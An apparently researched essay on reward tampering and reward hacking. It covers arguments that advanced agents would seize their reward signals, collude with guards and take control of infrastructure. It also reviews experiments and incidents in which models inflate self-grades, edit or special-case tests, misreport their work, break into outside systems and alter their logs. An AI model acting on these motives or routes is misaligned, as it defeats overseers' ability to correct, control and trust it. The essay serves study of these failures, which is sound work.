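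Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must treat some of its observations as evidence about what it is supposed to achieve. In the video games, this evidence is the score on the screen. For a chatbot assistant, it might be hearing the user say "perfect, that's great". Cohen regards saying that the assistant wants to hear those words and has no interest in reward as another way of describing the same thing. The words reach the assistant through a microphone, so it can learn to produce the sound without satisfying the user.

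This reply works against an agent whose goal is the observation itself, but not against one that treats the observation as evidence of something else and ignores evidence it has fabricated. The second agent would maximise the score it would have received without cheating. As long as no cheat is available, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises the actual score, and both receive the same rewards. The designers therefore can't determine from past rewards which of the two they have trained, just as the agent can't determine from them whether its reward comes from the box or the camera. If a cheat becomes available during training and nobody penalises it, training will favour the agent that uses it, because that agent earns more reward.

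### Why stop at the camera?

A wire carries the number from the camera to the computer, which stores it in a memory cell. Each later step gives another model that fits the data, and the same kind of test favours the later step every time. The hosts of Hear This Idea therefore asked why an agent clever enough to seize the camera wouldn't change its own code or memory instead, which seems far easier than fighting off the rest of the world.

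Cohen answered that an agent chooses actions by what its current model predicts. If it believes that reward is the number the camera records, then changing its code earns no extra reward, because the camera will still record the same number. If it believes that reward is the content of a memory cell, then filling the cell with the highest value earns reward only until somebody notices and switches the machine off. Under either model, the agent also has to protect whatever it controls. An agent that only rewrites its memory would earn less over the long run than one that also keeps people away from the computer.

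The value-of-testing formula gives another reason to stop testing early. Once the agent controls the camera, its reward is already close to the maximum, so it can gain little from a further test. If it gets 0.999 reward per step from the camera, a one-step test of the memory cell cannot gain more reward than it loses unless the agent has more than 1,000 steps left. Experiments on its own hardware could also damage its ability to act. Cohen says that an agent that is almost certain of maximum reward forever would become wary of doing things nobody has done before, such as taking its computer apart.

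The hosts also suggested that the agent might edit its code so that it believed in the magic box again, or erase its memory of low rewards. Cohen expects it to do neither. The edit would make the agent discard a hypothesis that its observations support, and if that hypothesis is right, the agent would give up all the reward it could have gained by acting on it. He also knows of no model consistent with past data in which forgetting a low reward would lead to higher ones.

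The agent could also control a link beyond the camera. Which link it controls makes little difference to the argument, because in every case the reward no longer depends on the box.

### Whether the agent can prevail

People would try to stop an agent that covered its camera, so the argument holds only if the agent could overcome them. Cohen takes this to mean controlling enough of the world's infrastructure that nobody can shut the agent down, which he agrees is very hard. His claim is about agents well beyond human ability, and he explicitly does not claim that an AI of merely human ability could do it. He sets no limit on how long the more capable agents might take to arrive.

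This restriction makes the argument hard to check before it matters. When asked, Cohen doubted that weaker agents would cause smaller versions of the same problem. If an agent that does anything suspicious gets shut down, tampering is a poor way to earn reward over the long term. A rational agent that couldn't prevail would therefore leave the camera alone, or test it only in ways nobody would notice. Since the argument predicts good behaviour from weaker agents, such behaviour is not evidence against it.

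One possible defence is to have other AI systems guard the camera. Cohen objects that these guards would also take control of their own rewards if they could. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them forever if they let it proceed. Two equally powerful agents would have a similar reason to cooperate, since most defences, such as one against comets, would protect both of their reward signals.

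Designers could instead set two agents against each other, so that one earns reward only if the other does not. Cohen considers this unstable and compares it to two people throwing basketballs at a hoop from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide above it every time. He thinks the agents might act mainly by persuading people, and as soon as one lost people's trust, the other would have a large advantage.

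In his case against guards, he assumes that they want their own reward and can do no better than accept the offer. His argument doesn't cover guards that don't want their own reward, or designers who can reward a guard enough for reporting the offer. The interview includes no calculation or experiment for any of these situations.

### Inert or hungry for resources

It isn't clear that an agent would be dangerous after gaining control of its reward. *What is wireheading*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the AI might stop doing anything, which could be harmless, or it might act to make sure nobody interferes.

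The case for expecting an inert agent is that tampering with the reward is easier than almost anything else the agent could do. An agent that can set its reward to the maximum has no use for further effort or intelligence. In a more radical version, the agent overwrites its estimate of its total future reward, not just the reward at each step, with the largest number the computer can hold. Nothing that happens later can lower that number, so the agent has no reason to care about being shut down.

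The reply to the radical version is that a planner has to evaluate overwriting its estimate before doing it, using its current estimate, which predicts the rewards it will actually receive. If overwriting the estimate would lead people to shut the agent down, the predicted rewards are low, however large a number the agent would store. An agent might still break itself this way by accident or because it modeled its own workings poorly, but its developers would probably then repair the fault and run it again.

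The simpler version overlooks the agent's future. Maximum reward now does not guarantee maximum reward later, and the standard objective adds up both. Cohen illustrates this with an agent that can raise its probability of maximum reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. The difference is tiny, but if failure would cost it the whole million years, the improvement is worth

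$$(10^{-6}-10^{-7})\times 1{,}000{,}000\ \text{years}=0.9\ \text{years}$$

of maximum reward. The agent should give up as much as eleven months of reward to get it. Maximising average reward instead of total reward makes no real difference, in Cohen's view, because the agent would still want to bring the average closer to 1.

People usually see using a lot of energy as bad in itself. An agent that only maximises reward doesn't, unless its designers find a way to make energy use count against it. In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. It would then compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, leaving none to grow food.

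This makes an inert agent unlikely if it plans far ahead and values every future reward, but the claim about every joule goes further than the argument supports. Cohen uses the risk of untried actions to explain why the agent wouldn't take its computer apart. The same risk counts against vast defence projects, which could fail or provoke a conflict. The agent would use more energy only where it expected a project to lower the total risk, though that could still be far more energy than people can spare.

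The reward the agent gets from ordinary work also matters, particularly before it has taken control. Suppose it gets $r$ a step by cooperating, would get 1 a step after a successful takeover, and would get nothing after a failed one. Over a long future, it gains by trying only if its chance of success exceeds $r$. A 70% chance is therefore enough if $r$ is 0.6, but not if $r$ is 0.95.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* develops this idea for AI systems whose wants are modest. An AI that wants only a high score for its current task has no distant future to protect, and developers can give it the score at almost no cost. The proposal is to guarantee such an AI nearly everything it wants unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. If the guaranteed outcome is worth 99% of the best one, and getting caught is worth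 nothing, the AI will cooperate unless

$$P(\text{success})>0.99\times P(\text{developers keep their word}).$$

An AI that fully trusts the developers would need a chance of success above 99%, while one that sees a 50% chance of them keeping their word would need only 49.5%.

The proposal doesn't help with an AI that wants reward far into the future, or that wants control over which version of itself the developers use. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. When Redwood Research tried part of the method on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it refused to choose. Redwood Research also accepts that the method would not contain AI systems vastly more powerful than people, since they could be confident enough of success to exceed even the 99% threshold.

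## What AI systems have done when the signal and the task diverged

Cohen writes about agents far more capable than people and predicts that weaker agents will mostly not tamper with their cameras. Present AI systems still have many chances to raise a score without doing the task, and researchers have begun to count how often they do so. Some of the evidence comes from small models trained for the purpose, and some from commercial models during testing or in actual use.

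A finished model doesn't learn from its test score, so the score is a reward signal only in a loose sense, though it comes from much the same chain of causes as a reward in training.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

The most direct comparison is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025). The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In two versions of the training, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1. One version used that grade as the reward, while the other used an external score and ignored the grade. A control version used an external score without self-grading.

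Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average external score. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. The prompts were the same in both cases, so using the grade as the reward accounts for the difference of about 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative when it did not.

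The 0.55 is harder to interpret because the external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Even a good summary usually scores well below 1, so a model that rated a decent summary 0.7 would look overconfident by this measure.

Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed near 0.05, below the control version's score of about 0.20. This is unsurprising because the reward no longer contained any information about the summary. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it still answered 75% of the questions correctly.

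This is input tampering, because the grade was supposed to reflect the quality of the answer and the model made it stop doing so. The tampering was also very easy, since the researchers made the grade part of the model's ordinary output. The experiment therefore shows what training does when tampering takes one step, but not whether a model would find a harder route.

### Gridworlds in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small grid puzzles from 2017. In five of the puzzles, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers want. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but did not describe the goal or the rewards.

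Four large models played 100 episodes of each puzzle, with at most 50 moves per episode. Three puzzles illustrate the range of results for two of the models:

| Puzzle | Unintended route | Kind | GPT-5-mini, observed / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | A short path that brings a penalty only if a supervisor is present | Gaming | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
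| Boat Race | Stepping on and off one reward tile instead of completing laps | Gaming | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every plant look watered | Input tampering | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

A gap between the observed and hidden rewards can have causes other than exploitation. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were ignoring the penalty rather than taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. In Boat Race, the hidden reward can exceed the observed one, so the hidden reward itself is more informative than the gap. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and came close to the maximum hidden reward, while GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells.

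Of the three, only Tomato Watering involves tampering, and the evidence that the model tampered is weak. Çağatan and Zhao consider GPT-5-mini's scores consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But the model got an observed reward of 13.3 out of a maximum of about 55, so it used the bucket far less than it could have. It may have found the bucket partly by accident, since nobody had told it what earned reward.

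An agent can also earn a high hidden reward by accident. In a puzzle that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got almost the maximum hidden reward because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked onto it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and had no comparable gap between the two rewards. After training on Boat Race, the two larger models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, although completing laps could have earned about 50. On Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the third stalled.

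Training therefore opened a gap, but on Absent Supervisor it also raised the hidden reward of these larger models well above the floor. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking compares a policy with a base policy. This result would not count as reward hacking if the base were the untrained model, but it would if the base were an agent that always took the safe path.

The training method explains why the models got stuck. It samples a group of four attempts from the same starting point and makes the better ones more likely. If none of the four includes a full lap, no comparison can favour laps, and the back-and-forth trick is easy to find. Çağatan and Zhao tried four remedies:

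- Giving credit for single steps instead of whole attempts led to the same result.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it.
- A longer history of past moves made no difference.
- A small bonus for randomness left the exploits in place, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

They did not train any model on Tomato Watering, so the finding that training widens the gap applies only to gaming.

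### Editing the tests or fitting the answer to them

Language models can also tamper with a reward function that is ordinary code. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were open to increasingly serious exploits, beginning with telling users what they wanted to hear. They then tested the models on a new task that let the models edit the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote that code in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials, though nobody had trained them to do so.

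Later experiments have found models editing their tests without a curriculum of this kind. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests that no honest solution could all pass, because one test contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

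Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and that the task counted as accepted when all tests passed. They registered their analysis for five models in advance and added Gemini and Kimi afterwards. Each model had 120 attempts:

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Edited the test file (tampering) | Fitted the code to the wrong test (gaming) |
|---|---|---|---|
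| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 |

Of 467 attempts that involved cheating, 27 (about 6%) involved tampering. In a typical example of gaming, Gemini wrote a correct program for a search task and added a line that returned the wrong answer for the exact input in the bad test.

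The models may simply have faced contradictory instructions and picked one, and a follow-up experiment largely supports this explanation. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 attempts. In the matching attempts without this guidance, the five models that had cheated did so 88% of the time.

The objection doesn't explain what the models told the user. In 97% of the attempts with cheating, the model's reasoning recognised the conflict, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. Kimi explained it in 70 of its 83 cases and Gemini in none. The objection also doesn't excuse the 27 edits to the test file, which the instructions explicitly prohibited.

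Asking the models beforehand would not have predicted any of this behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas from Ozer and Nti, then cheated in 86% of the programming attempts.

### Cheating rates of commercial models

Tasks that nobody can complete honestly invite cheating, so cheating rates on them are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and calculates each model's rate as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for the two Claude models and for Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

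| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's models alone range from 8% to 62.8%. A model's rate also depends heavily on the test scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on Ozer and Nti's impossible tasks but cheated in about 4% of Gray Swan's runs.

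These rates combine gaming and tampering. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That was gaming, because the measurement correctly showed that the space was free.

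The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1%.

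Common ways of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the scope of the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Finding a leaked answer is gaming because it leaves the scorer intact, but gaining control of the machine that runs the test would make tampering possible. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI infers that the details of training matter as well as ability.

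### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The largest incident so far also began in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to communicate, and a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

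According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks that an error had made impossible. They could produce the right answers in an unintended way, but believed that the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for a general way to fool or alter the scoring. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys.

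The agents spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check in the scoring process. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Some agents also ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, so that others could learn from the result. These experiments resemble Cohen and Hutter's paper test, except that an agent that ruined its own run had little left to gain from the answer.

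The incident included several kinds of behaviour:

- Breaking into Hugging Face was a way to get information. It did not change how anyone scored the agents.
- Some agents tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version. This would have been input tampering, because the scorer would have credited them with a success against the wrong software. METR never saw it succeed.
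- About 7% of the transcripts contained altered records of the agents' actions. This was tampering with something the agents believed the scorer would read. All the alterations METR found were small tests, and they had no effect on a scorer that didn't read transcripts.

By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to bypass the scorer. OpenAI defined the inquiry's scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material, and did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training.

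An incident like this cannot show whether contact with other agents caused the cheating, because agents with impossible tasks may have been more likely both to cheat and to seek out other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of contact in 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

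The effect carried over to new problems, where agents had no teammates' work to look at. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent cheating, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Vaid counts any cheating that passes an automated check, which could include tampering as well as gaming.

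### What tests and incidents can each establish

A constructed test can isolate a cause. Only an experiment could show that control of the reward raised grade inflation by 0.37, or that stating a priority ended the cheating on impossible tasks. The researchers also know how many attempts there were, so they can calculate a rate, but it depends on which options they build into the test and how tempting they make them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

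Incidents have the opposite strengths. Nobody designed the OpenAI agents' collaboration, so it cannot be an artefact of a researcher's idea of what cheating looks like. It is evidence that such behaviour can happen on a large scale, but not of how often it happens. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, covers a much larger collection of 3,607 reports of misbehaviour from public posts, but it does not establish how often misbehaviour happens either. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one.

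AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat it reported from old test transcripts, but it also warns that it may have missed some. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for checking, because AISI found that they did not consistently admit it. AISI also found that models said cheating was wrong less than half the time.

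*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in an existing set of programming tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This avoids the need for a human or AI judge to detect the planted exploits, but catching any others would still require one.

The best-supported finding, because tests and incidents agree on it, is that AI systems are much more likely to cheat when a task is impossible. The OpenAI incident and the most striking case in AISI's tests both began with tasks that were impossible by mistake. In AISI's case, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure. Ozer and Nti made their tasks impossible on purpose and also found a great deal of cheating. None of these results measure how often models cheat in everyday use.

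### Why gaming is more common than tampering

Gaming appears far more often than tampering wherever researchers have separated the two. The user reports show the same pattern, with 217 mentioning reward hacking and 45 mentioning tampering with tests, though these categories overlap and an AI classifier assigned them.

Much of the difference is probably due to access. An agent always controls its own answer, and it can game a flawed test with the same actions it would use to solve the task. To tamper, it needs access to the test file, the timer or the log, which developers often restrict. When Africa and Ting's self-grading models could set the reward by writing a single number, the models learned to do so within 500 rounds of training, even though they were small and old by current standards.

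Access can't be the whole explanation, because every model in Ozer and Nti's experiment could edit the tests. But fitting the code to the bad test earned the same result without breaking the explicit rule about the test file. An agent gains nothing by tampering when gaming the test already earns the full score, and tampering may be more likely to get its work rejected.

Training by trial and error also tends to find gaming before tampering. The Boat Race trick differs from ordinary play by a couple of moves, so an agent finds it in the first few attempts and earns reward immediately. A form of tampering that takes twenty correct steps earns nothing until the last one, so an agent is unlikely to learn it by chance. The OpenAI agents, which could plan, divided the work among themselves and continued for days without succeeding in fooling the scorer.

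The record probably also understates tampering, because an agent that alters a log may remove the evidence, whereas anyone can still inspect a program with a special case for one test. As of June 2026, the collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* included no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs. A month later, the OpenAI agents were altering their transcripts. METR identified 96 altered transcripts, later found several that its search had missed, and could not rule out more extensive changes that were harder to see.

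## Whether trained systems aim at the reward itself

How often a system cheats does not show what it was aiming for. A coding model that fits its program to a faulty test may be aiming for a high score, or it may be repeating a habit that worked in training. This matters for Cohen's argument because his agent experiments with its camera to get more reward. An agent whose goal is apricots on plates, and which receives reward only as a side effect, has no reason to run that experiment.

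### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that pursue reward. His argument begins with what the algorithm does with the number. In the simplest methods that adjust a policy from past rewards, the update after an action $a_t$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, $h_t$ for what the agent has observed so far, and α for a small step size. $G_t$ is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards. The last factor is the change in the weights that makes the action more probable, and the return only scales it. Reward therefore determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation produced the action. The formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward, let alone aim at it.

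Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. When a reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button causes its rewards, it could seize the button, but its past rewards have strengthened plans about rubbish rather than buttons. It may also have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. Turner thinks people usually avoid becoming addicts for a similar reason.

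Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. Turner is responding to the common argument that training must select for agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for spreading genes, but most people do not make that their main aim in life.

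He also does not accept the argument from convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems hold only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which would soon destroy a real robot.

Turner acknowledges limits to this objection. It concerns policies shaped by past reward, and he agrees that AIXI, which plans explicitly for reward, would seize control of its reward signal. The objection also depends on when the robot gains access to the button. A robot that accidentally bumps the button early in training is rewarded and becomes more likely to press it again, so Turner would keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences. Developers don't always take this precaution. The self-grading language models described in the previous section could write their own reward from the start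 of training, and they learned to inflate it.

### What Turner changed in 2025

As reports of language models cheating on coding tests accumulated, people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In December 2025, he replied that the reports concerned a different behavior from his claim, which was about systems that try to raise their reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Almost all the behavior researchers had observed was gaming. Models in Denison and colleagues' experiment could edit their own reward code but almost never did.

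The OpenAI agents of July 2026 fit this account less well, since they spent days looking for ways to fool or alter their scoring. But many of them had impossible tasks, and wanting a passing score on such a task is different from wanting reward in general.

Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022, he had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, before it had formed other goals. He considered this unlikely because a new agent has no concept of reward. A language model, however, has already learned about reinforcement learning from text by the time it receives its first reward. It can therefore reason about what would score well from the start, and training can reinforce that reasoning like any other.

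He gave two more reasons for taking the possibility more seriously than before. Language models have learned the stereotype of the clever AI that chases reward, and they may act it out. He had also come to think that developers could easily make a language model prioritize almost anything, including reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not by itself produce a reward optimiser, and he specified what would prove him wrong. The system would have to prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and on varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and this behaviour would have to emerge from standard training, without instructions or examples that promote maximising reward.

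### Whether high reward requires trying for it

Cohen replied that exceptional reward is hard to collect without trying for it. In the unfamiliar video games he describes, a habit that earns points in one game is of little use in the next, but finding out what earns points works in all of them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related argument that every task reinforces an aim that applies everywhere, while only mazes reinforce an aim such as finding the exit. Turner had considered this in 2022 and answered that varied training selects equally for agents that do whatever each task rewards, so wanting reward is only one of several motives that would fit.

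A language model could instead learn to follow its instructions, a motive as general as reward-seeking. The two motives earn different rewards only where the grader and the instructions disagree. Suppose 2% of training tasks have tests that contradict their instructions. A model that can solve every task and always follows the instructions passes the tests on 98% of tasks. A model that tries to satisfy the grader, and always predicts correctly what the grader will accept, passes them on every task. This advantage is small, but it favours reward-seeking throughout training. It disappears if the reward-seeking model misjudges the grader on more than 2% of tasks.

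Cohen's reply is therefore strongest for agents that can predict their graders well and whose graders are often wrong. It is weaker where the instructions accurately describe the rewarded behaviour, because an agent that follows them then gets just as much reward.

### Motives close to reward

Redwood Research argues that reward is only one of several aims that training could favour for the same reasons. It calls systems with such aims fitness-seekers. A motive's fitness is how well it survives training and selection and so continues to influence the AI's behaviour after release.

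| Motive | What the system pursues | How it differs from the classic reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | A high score for the current run | This is the classic reward-seeker |
| Return on the action | Strong reinforcement of the current action alone | It has no stake in rewards that belong to other actions |
| Influence in deployment | Being the system that developers put to work | It gives up reward when high reward would get it removed |

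The first two motives are hard to tell apart in language models because developers usually give one reward at the end of a run. Every action in the run then has the same return, so both motives lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs if developers reward individual steps.

A schemer, by contrast, wants influence to achieve a long-term goal. Redwood Research thinks training may favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to keep working out that high reward serves its goal. That extra reasoning earns no reward during training and might fade. Training could also produce a mix of narrower motives that together earn high reward. Redwood Research does not count a fixed habit, such as copying expected answers into the code, as fitness-seeking.

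Developers can test for reward-seeking by offering a system real control over its own training on an isolated computer and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that wants only a high score for the current run should accept, even if its developers will then refuse to release it. Declining is ambiguous, because a system that wants to be released should decline, and so should one that wants to do its job. A system may also decline because it doesn't believe the offer, and training it not to accept could just make it more suspicious.

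These distinctions also affect how dangerous a reward-seeker would be. If it cares only about the current run, and that run ends when it submits a short program, it has little time to take control of its reward signal. Taking control becomes a more plausible strategy if it treats its whole deployment as a single run.

### Why the same behaviour fits different motives

Let $I(x)$ be what the developers want in situation $x$, and $G(x)$ what the grader rewards. A system that shares the developers' intentions does $I(x)$, while a reward-seeker does what it believes $G(x)$ is. When $I(x) = G(x)$ and the reward-seeker's belief is correct, the two behave identically and so earn the same reward.

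More varied training helped in CoinRun, but it doesn't separate an agent that seeks reward from one that pursues the intended goal. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour in the new situations, the reward-seeker behaves as intended and keeps its motive. Training favours the reward-seeker if the grader rewards something else.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers another source of evidence. But Turner points out that a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" has several possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating texts about AI. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

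Models can also act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of runs but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

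*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests for reward-seeking more directly, by putting the request in conflict with the reward. The model is asked for an odd or an even number, while a stray tag suggests that the opposite kind earns reward. A late o3 checkpoint followed the tag more often than either an early checkpoint or the version OpenAI released. It followed the tag when the tag was named "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when the name was a word such as "cost", so it wasn't simply following any conspicuous hint.

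The late checkpoint sometimes still followed the tag when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned. It also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. When the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

A capable model may treat the conflict in such prompts as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with the user because they thought graders would reward that choice, so siding with the user can be a form of reward-seeking. To avoid this problem, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader before it saw the task.

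### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They instilled these beliefs by training the model further on invented documents. One test involved list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and ordinary loops that do the same job.

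1. The researchers described a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores for comprehensions, and another in which users prefer loops.
2. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including academic papers, company memos and news articles.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets of documents. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
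4. Both copies did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

If $f$ is the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has the feature. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what graders and people prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model cannot get the answer by imitation.

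The opposing party is necessary because a belief about the grader alone can change behaviour for reasons other than reward-seeking. If a model learns that graders like comprehensions, it may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues add that the documents might simply make comprehensions come to mind more easily. The first problem occurred in early experiments, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started using them.

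The researchers tested three neutral choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping when one occurs. They set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against an invented European law that they expected to matter little.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues think it had learned to favour users poorly, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. The measure is therefore more reliable for comparing related models than for determining which party a single model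 favours most.

### What happened to o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capability-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some others.

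They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In this test, a supervisor gives the model administrator rights only if it promises never to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing no matter what and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences.

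| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

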